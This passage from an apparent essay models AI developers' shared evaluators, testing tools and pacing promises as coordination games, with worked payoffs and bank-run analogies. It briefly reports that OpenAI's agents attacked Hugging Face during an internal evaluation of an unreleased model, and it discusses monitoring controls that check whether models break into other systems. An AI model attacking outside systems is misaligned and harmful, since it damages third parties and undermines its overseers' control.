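Bak-Coleman argues that the standard also misses important conflicts of interest. It covers evaluation staff who currently work for the developer, but not those who recently left or hope to join. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. He also objects that no checklist can deal with the prospect that a developer will reward a favourable report with future access.

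His proposal to borrow medicine's stricter conflict-of-interest rules would probably make evaluators more trustworthy. But most experts in the field have some connection to the companies, so the rules would also leave fewer evaluators, at least until more people train elsewhere. That shortage would be real scarcity rather than a coordination failure.

### Open tools and Hugging Face

Shared software is more durable than a shared evaluator in one respect, because the code still exists if its maintainer quits. If the UK government stopped maintaining Inspect, its open-source testing program, somebody else could take it over. METR used to run its tests on its own system, Vivaria, and later moved to Inspect. Moves like this make Inspect more useful to everyone, because groups that use it can run each other's tests.

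The main danger is that developers neglect to maintain the shared tool. Suppose an engineer's time costs one developer 3 units and improves the tool by 1 unit for each of five developers. The group gains 5 in total, but the contributing developer spends 3 to get 1 back, so each does better to leave the work to the others, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Public funding avoids this problem because the institute maintains the tool whether or not each user has paid, but it leaves users dependent on one government's budget.

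If the institute stopped, several users might each maintain a private copy. Each copy could work well, but small differences in how they run or score tests would make results harder to compare. Choosing a common copy would then be a coordination problem, even if paying for its upkeep was not. Some tools also depend on an evaluator's survival. Transluce, for example, offers Docent, a program for studying how AI agents behave, so if its evaluations lost support, developers that use only its software could also be affected.

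Hugging Face is harder to replace because people use it to find models and data that others have published. According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Nvidia already supplies most AI developers with chips and guarantees the income of some cloud companies, so the purchase gives it influence over another resource that developers share.

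Users can copy public models and data to another site, but a user who moves alone loses contact with everyone who stays. Most will therefore stay as long as they expect others to. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open, because widely available models encourage people to buy chips. If it favoured its own products or restricted competitors, users would have a reason to leave, and fear of being left on a declining site could speed up the departures. This is an inference from the theory, not a prediction that Nvidia will break its promise.

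### When developers test each other's models

Developers can also test each other's models without a third party. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety testing, hoping to find problems their own tests had missed, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. Comparing the results made each company's faults easier to see. In one set of tests, Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

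This arrangement is close to the original game with two developers. If one closes its models, the other is unlikely to keep its own open for long, but both may prefer continuing together to testing alone. The arrangement needs no separate organisation, so the developers can restart it fairly easily after a break.

Rivalry is the obvious weakness of joint testing between developers. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who called for more joint testing, said the cutoff was unrelated to the joint testing. Even so, a developer can interrupt a safety test by withdrawing its model over a commercial dispute. Two companies that test each other may also be lenient in the hope of receiving the same treatment, a temptation that an evaluator with no model of its own does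 not have.

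## Promises that last only while rivals keep theirs

Developers that fear others will leave can promise to stay. A promise helps only if it changes what the others expect, and some promises that sound firm do not change those expectations.

### Three ways to promise

In the testing game with two developers, each gets 15 if both stay, a developer that stays while the other leaves loses 10, and one that leaves gets 5. Suppose A makes a promise, B hears it, and A always keeps its word.

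If A promises to stay, B gets 15 by staying or 5 by leaving, so B stays. The promise removes the bad equilibrium, but if A is wrong about B's payoffs, A may be the only one that stays. In the prisoner's dilemma version, B gets 20 by leaving while A stays, so B leaves and A loses 10.

"I stay if you stay" protects A, but its effect depends on timing. If B must choose first and A can see the choice, B knows it will get 15 by staying and 5 by leaving, so it stays. The promise also works in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would leave if B did, and B could never collect the 20. But if both developers make this promise and each waits for the other, they can keep their promises by both staying or by both leaving, so the original problem remains. A contract that takes effect only once both have signed would solve it, because a developer that signs alone is not bound, and one that signs along with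 its partner gets 15.

The promise "I leave if you leave" adds nothing in the testing game. A would leave anyway if B left, since leaving gives it 5 instead of −10, and the promise doesn't commit A to staying if B stays. The same promise can be useful as a threat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers play every year and each would leave for good if the other left. A developer that leaves gets 20 once and 5 a year afterwards, instead of 15 every year. If it values next year's payoff at *δ* times this year's, it stays as long as *δ* is at least one third. Even then, both leaving from the start is an equilibrium too.

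When a service has more than two members, a promise to leave if another member leaves can do harm. The service shared by five developers can survive on four fees, but if every member will leave as soon as any other does, it needs all five. Under the global-games rule, it then survives only if it is worth at least 75 to each member, up from 37.5.

### What makes a promise credible

Companies don't always keep their word. In the testing game, A's only reason to break a promise to stay is fear that B will leave, and a penalty for leaving makes A less likely to act on that fear. If A must pay *F* when it leaves, staying is worth it when

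25*p* − 10 ≥ 5 − *F*, that is, when *p* ≥ (15 − *F*)/25.

A penalty of 5 lowers A's belief threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, and a penalty above 15 makes A stay regardless of what it expects B to do. In the prisoner's dilemma version, penalizing both developers by between 5 and 15 turns the game into an assurance game. A higher penalty makes staying the best choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

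Paying in advance works like a penalty. If A has already paid its nonrefundable fee of 10, leaving no longer saves that money, and the threshold falls to 0.2. Anthropic's contract with Amazon for computing capacity is credible for a similar reason, since Anthropic has to pay the difference if it uses less than it promised.

A penalty works only if somebody can tell in time that a company has broken its promise. Outsiders can check a promise to pay a stated sum by a stated date far more easily than a promise to be careful. An escape clause adds another problem if the company that made the promise also decides whether the clause applies.

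### A model of racing and pacing

The economists Fudenberg and Koh recently modelled promises to slow down. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change.

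There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, and it may grow as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold.

Until a disaster happens, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

e^(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ),

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms gain when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*.

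Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed *g*, so they never rise above the threshold. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when, if ever, to stop and wait.

For a worked case, let *α* be 0.3, *β* 0.1, *r* 0.25 and *g* 0.5, with time in years. Both firms start on the threshold, each earning 1 a year, and the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, and each firm is worth

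1/(0.25 − 0.1) ≈ 6.67.

If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, but only until the disaster. Each firm is then worth

1/(0.25 − 0.2 + *λ*) = 1/(0.05 + *λ*).

Joint pacing is worth more once *λ* exceeds 0.1, which is roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster a year.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could decide together. Each firm's own choice depends on two cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is also 0.1. It matches the earlier figure because a firm that races forever can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. If pacing is worth less than that, it can't last.

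The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.15, determines whether racing is still an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and on the threshold, and its rival will never slow down. If the leader briefly drops from full speed to 0.5, it gives up profit growth at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and avoids a hazard of *λ*, so it gains only if *λ* is above 0.15. When both firms slow down, each also benefits from the other's slower progress, which is worth 0.05 and explains the gap between the cutoffs.

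| Hazard per year | Each firm's value if both race | If both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | 6.67 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

The middle row has the same structure as the testing game, with a good and a bad equilibrium. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.7, they would be 0.06 and 0.09, and a hazard of 0.12 would rule out the racing equilibrium. The discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows with distance, patient firms are more willing to pace, because they care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

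These regions apply when firms look only at current capabilities and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms react to past behaviour. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values it at least as much as joint racing. They can do so with a grim trigger, in which both pace until either departs from the plan, and then both race forever. Racing from the start is still an equilibrium too.

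### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

A grim trigger works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. In one version of the model, a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed delay *L*, when the firm deploys its new AI system. The system earns profits and creates risk only from then on. A firm can therefore race in secret for *L* years and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds.

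In the worked case with a hazard of 0.12, secret racing against a firm that paces is worth

8.33 − 2.45e^(−0.12*L*).

That is 5.88 with no delay and passes 6.67, the value of pacing, when the delay reaches about 3.2 years. With a hazard of 0.105, the longest delay at which pacing can hold is about eight months. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any delay, and at or above the upper cutoff, it can hold at any delay.

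The delay also affects how much trust is needed for restraint. Suppose each firm can either race from the start or pace until it sees its rival racing. Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate belief thresholds for this choice, but the payoffs follow from their formulas. Racing together is worth 5.88 and pacing together 6.67, as before.

| Delay in years | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races | Belief threshold for pacing |
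|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.91 | 5.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6.16 | 5.13 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6.62 | 4.18 | 0.98 |

If a firm would learn within about five weeks that its rival is racing, it can reasonably try restraint even if it thinks the rival will probably race, because it would lose little in that time, but if learning this would take three years, it has to be almost certain that the rival will hold back too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models that a developer has not yet deployed.

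After endorsing calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, each company would know less about what its rivals had built.

Withheld models can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that included an unreleased model. Fudenberg and Koh's version with a delay leaves out such accidents. Including them would make hidden progress more dangerous, but it would also make secret racing less attractive, because a firm would face the risk before it earned anything.

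The model concerns the pace of development and contains no shared resource. Neither firm contributes to the safety threshold, and neither can slow its rise by withdrawing support. One firm racing at full speed endangers both, whereas the five-member testing service can keep operating after losing one member. The model would apply to shared resources if shared evaluators and safety tools sped up safety research. A run on those resources would then lower *g* and raise both cutoffs, making firms more likely to race. This link is an inference and not part of the model.

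### Earlier accounts of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh classify the model as a static game, in which each developer decides only once. No developer in such a game can see that a rival has slowed down and then respond, so a promise that depends on what rivals do cannot work.

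Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe responsible development as a collective action problem and name five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is trust between developers, which in the testing game is the probability *p*. The other four correspond to its payoffs, and changing any one of them by 5 lowers the belief threshold from 0.6 to 0.5:

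| Condition | In the testing game | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High shared gains from cooperating | Both stay | 15 to 20 |
| Little to lose if the other doesn't cooperate | Stay alone | −10 to −5 |
| Little to gain by exploiting the other | Leave a partner that stays | 5 to 0 |
| High shared losses if nobody cooperates | Both leave | 5 to 0 |

Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on research, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. A joint evaluator could help with several of these.

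They also doubt that being first is very valuable, as many models of AI races assume. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to cut corners. AI development may also have no finishing line. Fudenberg and Koh's model has none, and firms in it compete for as long as they survive.

Askell and colleagues assume in much of their analysis that companies are driven only by profit, though they find this implausible. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A developer that expects its rivals to act only in self-interest has less reason to trust their promises or keep its own.

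### Promises with and without a rivals clause

OpenAI reportedly failed to keep a July 2023 promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured to date, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The words "to date" fixed the amount, so if OpenAI's capacity later grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2 percent of it. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule and named nobody to check whether it kept the pledge. In May 2024 it dissolved the team doing this work, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised capacity.

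The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

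This is a softened form of "I leave if you leave". Public notice makes it harder to use the clause as a pretext, and the floor limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If two developers both kept such a floor, they could not push each other's safeguards down, because neither could go below the other. But a third developer without such a policy could lower the floor for both. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

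Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. If two companies with this rule were level, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, firms that are level on the threshold both hold back. The new condition frees Anthropic from having to pause in a close race, when it would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

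*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says Anthropic also pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post describes this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Such a promise becomes weaker as it covers more rivals. Even if each of four rivals had an independent 80 percent chance of slowing down, all four would do so only about 41 percent of the time.

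### The letter and the two essays

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures when The Decoder reported on it in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not promise to slow down themselves. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

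The signatories included senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they signed as individuals and disagreed about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, thought the main value was shared awareness that coordination was needed. This matters in a global game because each signatory can now see that the others have publicly acknowledged the problem, although they still know little about what their employers will do.

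*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, contains promises of different kinds. Anthropic committed unconditionally to embedded evaluators. Common limits on the pace of progress would require coordination across companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. A third step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic was therefore proposing to slow down if others did, without giving a date or a number.

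Amodei treats evaluators as essential to verifying any promise about pace. That fits the result on hidden progress, provided evaluators can see enough and report it to rivals soon enough.

Amodei said on 30 November that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Neither promise depended on rivals doing the same. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry and, according to Tech Trenches, wants Congress to impose it on every leading lab.

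The 14-day wait would probably slow Anthropic only a little. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, two weeks without any such help would set Anthropic back about one week, and the setback could be smaller because it can still use its older models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if every wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits would add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the longer rule.

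Outsiders can't easily check either promise. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The delay itself is probably real. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the claim about a delay Anthropic had already chosen more believable, but it doesn't support a promise about the next one.

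### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page agreement, each company accepts four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
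- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The wording is unconditional. The companies say they are committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted passages do not allow a company to withdraw because a rival has failed to comply. The commitment therefore has the form of an "I stay" promise, the kind most likely to remove a bad equilibrium.

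The accord is much weaker in substance. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill, both of which are hard to value in advance. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon, which both rent computing capacity to AI developers, attended the meeting but did not sign.

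The accord also leaves open what compliance means. It doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could replace a demanding evaluator with a lenient one and still have an external evaluator. The accord supports demand for outside evaluation, but a shared service would need companies to commit to staying with a particular evaluator, which the accord doesn't require. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those standards could narrow this gap.

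The signatories and the White House differed over how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord does not limit the speed of development.

A modest promise can also take the place of a stronger one, because a company with two overlapping promises can point to whichever it has kept. When OpenAI linked its November pilots with outside evaluators to the accord, thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Sam Altman's stronger September pledge, and took the omission as a sign that it was retreating from that pledge. The pilots could still be a first step toward the pledge.

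### The case against slowing down alone

Amodei defends continuing to build AI on the grounds that refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, a condition Anthropic itself would judge.

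Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports him. In the worked case, with a hazard of 0.12, a firm that paces forever while its rival races forever is worth about 3.13, compared with 5.88 if it had raced too. The rival is worth 8.33. The pacing firm's restraint doesn't reduce the danger at all, because the racing firm alone determines how far the most capable model is above the threshold.

A firm can lose much less if its restraint is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. If the rival never slows down, the leader loses only about 1.5 percent of its value. That loss might be worth accepting to learn whether the rival would slow down too.

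The defence also assumes that rivals will not slow down, and using it can help make that true. At a hazard of 0.12, both firms would slow down if each expected the other to, but if each announces that the other never will, each gives the other a reason to race. The defence is more convincing when the rival is a foreign government whose laboratories nobody can inspect than when both rivals are American companies that admit outside evaluators, because the foreign government's progress would probably take longer to notice.

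Amodei also argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. If he is right, a company can gain more than it loses from a unilateral promise. However, his evidence comes from his own company's recruiting, and a practice that helps attract staff may be very different from one that delays development by months.

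thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races in order to lead on safety makes others race as well, toward both safer practices and more powerful AI. That is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. The concession weakens the case for staying in front at any price, but the reply doesn't solve the problem of a rival that would race anyway.

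Other critics distrust the motive for a joint slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was already winning when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden new companies and protect established ones.

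The terms of a slowdown determine whether it protects the leader. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down waits until its rival has caught up. A leader that offered to wait would be giving up its lead, so its rivals would have more reason to believe the offer.

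## Guarantees, disclosure and legal duties that keep members in

Promises work by changing what developers expect of one another. A guarantee can work even if developers still expect others to leave, because it reduces what they lose when that happens.

The testing service shared by five developers charges each a fee of 10 and needs four fees to run. Its tests are worth 25 to each member, while in-house tests are worth 5. Under the global-games rule, a developer at the margin puts the chance that enough others stay at 0.4. Staying is then worth 0.4 × 25 − 10 = 0 on average, which is less than 5, so all five leave. Each remedy below changes one part of this calculation.

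### Refunds and compensation

If the evaluator refunds the whole fee when the service closes, a member that stays gets 15 if the service survives and 0 if it doesn't. With a 0.4 chance of survival, staying is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 on average, more than the 5 from leaving. A refund of 8.33 of the 10 would make the two choices equal. Even with a full refund, a member that stays gets 0 instead of 5 when the service closes, because it has spent the year without tests of its own. All five leaving therefore remains an equilibrium, but the chance of survival at which staying matches leaving falls from 0.6 to one third.

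A refund costs nothing if the evaluator holds the fees until it knows how many developers have paid. If it has already spent the fees on staff, someone else has to cover refunds of up to 30, since at most three members can remain when the service closes.

Crowdfunding sites use a version of this called an assurance contract, which collects money only if enough people sign. If the developers learn whether enough of them have signed before giving up their own tests, signing can't hurt them. A signer gets 15 if the contract takes effect and 5 if it doesn't. But a developer that expects the contract to fail also gets 5 by not signing, so too few may still sign.

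Alexander Tabarrok (1998) closed that gap with the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays signers a bonus if too few sign. With a bonus of 1, a signer gets 6 when the contract fails and 15 when it succeeds, compared with 5 for a developer that stays out, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok wanted to fund public goods, which people can enjoy without paying. The testing service is an easier case because only members get the results.

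The same idea can protect a service that is already running. Suppose a guarantor promises to pay each remaining member just over 15 if the service closes. That covers the lost fee of 10 and the forgone in-house tests worth 5, so each member does best by staying, whatever the others do. All five stay, the service remains open, and the guarantor pays nothing.

Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to join a bank run, because they know they will get their money back. American bank runs became much rarer after the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s.

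### Reserves and signatures

A reserve makes the service less likely to close. With 10 in reserve, three fees are enough to keep it open. A developer at the margin now sees a 0.6 chance that enough others will stay, so staying pays 0.6 × 25 − 10 = 5, the same as leaving. With 20 in reserve, two fees are enough, the chance rises to 0.8, and staying pays 10.

If only two developers stay, though, a reserve of 20 keeps the service open for one year and then runs out. Unless somebody refills it, the two developers face the original problem the following year. A reserve above 20 would be too large, because it could keep the service open for a single developer, at a cost of 40 for tests worth 25.

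The developers can also sign binding contracts one at a time and in public. All five then sign, for the same reason that all five stay when they choose in turn. Even if the first refuses, the other four will sign, since each can see that the service needs all four. This costs nothing, but whoever signs first has to trust the later ones to see that signing is in their interest. A refund would protect the first signer if they failed to see this.

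The table compares the remedies. Its third column gives the lowest value of the tests, *V*, at which the service survives. Keeping the service is worthwhile when *V* is 15 or more.

| Remedy | Payoff from staying at *V* = 25 | Service survives from *V* = | Largest payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.5 | none |
| Refund of the fee | 6 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Reserve of 10 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Reserve of 20 | 10 | 18.75 | 20 |
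| Compensation of just over 15 | 9 | 15 | 45 |
| Binding signatures in turn | 15 | 15 | none |

### Covering only some of the members

A guarantor does not have to cover everyone. The economist Ilya Segal studied how an organiser can "divide and conquer" a group by paying some members enough to take part whatever the rest do, so that their participation attracts the others. In the example, the guarantor could promise compensation to three developers. Those three would stay, and the other two would need no promise because each could count on three partners. An outright subsidy with the same effect would cost just over 45 every year, whereas compensation due only on closure would cost nothing.

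József Sákovics and Jakub Steiner (2012) concluded that when members are unsure what the others will do, a subsidy should target those whose participation matters most to the others and who depend least on the others themselves. A large developer that pays two of the five fees and has good tests of its own is such a member. If a guarantee makes it certain to stay, the remaining developers put their chance of success at two thirds, and staying is worth about 6.7 to them. The same guarantee to an ordinary member raises the chance only to one half, and staying is then worth 2.5, which is too little to keep them in.

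### Suspending withdrawals and lending in a crisis

Before deposit insurance, a bank facing a run could stop paying out. In Diamond's example, if the bank always stops paying after 25 withdrawals, the 75 patient depositors know that $68 will stay invested and that each of them will get $1.81, so they wait. Diamond and Dybvig show that this works perfectly only when the bank knows how many depositors need cash, because if 40 need it, 15 of them can't withdraw.

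A testing service could likewise let only one developer leave each year. Four fees would always come in, and every member that stayed would get 15. But a developer that wanted to leave because the evaluator had leaked its secrets might have to wait behind one that had found a cheaper supplier. The contract could exempt developers that leave for a good cause, but this would give developers a reason to make up a cause.

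A lender of last resort lends to an institution that can't borrow anywhere else. The usual rule comes from the nineteenth-century writer Walter Bagehot, who wanted central banks to lend freely in a panic, against good security and at a high rate of interest. He also wanted the lender to rescue only sound institutions and to announce its terms in advance. If two of the five developers left, such a lender could give the testing service 10 to get through the year. If they came back, a fee of 12 the next year would repay the loan, and each member would still gain 13.

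Lenders of this kind have a good historical record. The economist Michael Bordo found that Britain's last banking panic was in 1866, and that the Bank of England prevented others in 1878, 1890 and 1914. Private groups have played the same role. In the panic of 1857, New York's clearing house, an association of banks, issued certificates that its members could use to settle debts with one another. AI developers could set up a similar fund for the evaluators they share, though Bordo concluded that the job needs a public authority.

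An evaluator would be harder to lend to than a bank. It has no loans or bonds to offer as security, and its staff can leave. The lender would also have to decide within weeks whether the evaluator's tests were any good. The economist Charles Goodhart doubts that even central banks can reliably tell a sound bank from an unsound one in the time a crisis allows.

### What guarantees cost

Guarantees create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Suppose the tests deteriorate until they are worth only 12 to each member. The developers would do better to use their own tests, and the service should close. But if compensation is 16, three developers can deliberately stay, let the service fail and each keep 6 after fees, which is more than the 5 they would get by leaving. The guarantor would then pay 48 in total. A fourth developer will not join them,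 because its fee would keep the service open and it would get only 2.

A plain refund doesn't have this flaw. With tests worth 12, a member gets 2 if the service survives and 0 if it closes, so everyone leaves. The refund does less to prevent panic, but members still have something to lose, so they have a reason to watch the evaluator. The evaluator may also have less incentive to do good work if its income is safe regardless.

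If the five developers fund a reserve of 20 themselves, each pays 4 and gains 11 in the first year instead of 15. Each would accept this, but only if it expects the others to pay, so the reserve needs its own assurance contract. An outside guarantor would avoid that problem, but it would have some power over what an evaluator reports because it could decide whether the evaluator survives.

Finally, a guarantee does little if members doubt it. Suppose a guarantor promises 15 on closure, but the developers think it only 50 percent likely to pay. Staying is then worth 4.5 on average, so they leave. They will stay only if they think payment is at least 56 percent likely. If the guarantor promises only to refund the fee of 10, that threshold rises to about 83 percent, because 10 is closer to the smallest payment that would keep them in. Members have most reason to doubt a guarantor that would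 be in financial trouble at the same time as the evaluator, as a foundation with its wealth in AI shares might be. They can more easily trust money already held in a separate account than a promise to pay.

### What AI developers have now

Several existing arrangements resemble these remedies, but most of them serve other purposes.

| Arrangement | Main purpose | Possible effect on a withdrawal |
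|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue guarantees | Helping cloud companies finance data centres | Lenders lose less if tenants leave |
| US National AI Research Resource | Giving researchers access to computing | An evaluator might replace lost capacity |
| AI Safety Fund | Grants for safety research | Some evaluators depend less on a single funder |
| Anthropic's 90-day notice terms with SpaceX | Flexibility for landlord and tenant | Each side has time to find a replacement |
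| Anthropic's contract with Amazon | Secure capacity and secure revenue | Leaving early saves little money |

Only Nvidia's guarantees directly address the risk that customers will leave, and they protect data centres and their lenders. There is no known comparable promise to the clients or funders of an AI evaluator.

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It connects academic researchers and teachers with computing capacity, data and models from public agencies and companies. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run it for the longer term. The programme widens access, but it awards capacity by application and has no duty to supply an evaluator whose cloud provider has just withdrawn.

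Public computing could do more if evaluators had a standing right to use it. Suppose computing makes up 10 of the testing service's yearly cost of 40, and a public programme supplies it free. Three fees would then be enough, as with a reserve of 10, but the help would not run out after a year. This arrangement would also suit METR, which accepts free computing but no money from AI companies. The protection would last only as long as the programme was funded.

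Pooled funding already exists on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in 2023, with initial funding of just over $10 million. A shared fund makes it harder for one developer to punish an evaluator by withholding money. But a fund that awards separate grants has no obligation to step in when an evaluator's other backers leave. To work as a reserve, it would have to set money aside and specify in advance the conditions for paying it out.

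A ninety-day notice period helps if the landlord can find another tenant in that time, but every lender also learns that the tenant is leaving. Long contracts keep members in, but they can encourage hoarding in a tight market.

### When disclosure calms members and when it alarms them

A reserve reassures members only if they know about it. Suppose the testing service has either 20 in reserve or nothing, and its members can't tell which. Let *h* be the probability they assign to a full reserve. For a developer at the margin, the chance that enough others stay is then 0.8*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*), and staying is worth it when *h* is at least one half.

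If members think an evaluator's reserve is probably empty, they leave even when it is full, and publishing the accounts would save the service. If they think it is probably full, they stay even when it is empty, and publishing the accounts would start a run that could destroy a service worth keeping.

If an evaluator published only good news, members would soon learn to treat silence as a sign of an empty reserve. Reporting on fixed dates avoids that problem because the timing reveals nothing. Frequent reports also tend to break bad news into smaller pieces, though even a small piece can do damage when every developer knows that the others have read it.

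Disclosing information about banks can set off runs or calm investors, as two US cases suggest. In August 1932 the names of banks that had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency that lent to struggling banks, became public. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that depositors treated a bank's name on the list as a sign of weakness and that runs often followed. In May 2009 US regulators published stress tests of 19 large banks after the Treasury had promised capital to any that couldn't raise it privately. Many economists credit the tests with calming investors. Government support was available in both cases, but in 2009 investors could see it alongside any bad results, whereas in 1932 the bad news was that a bank had used it.

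This suggests that an AI evaluator should arrange the reserve fund before publishing the accounts, and regularly report the fund's size without announcing each use. Publishing how many members have renewed also helps, because members fear that others will leave.

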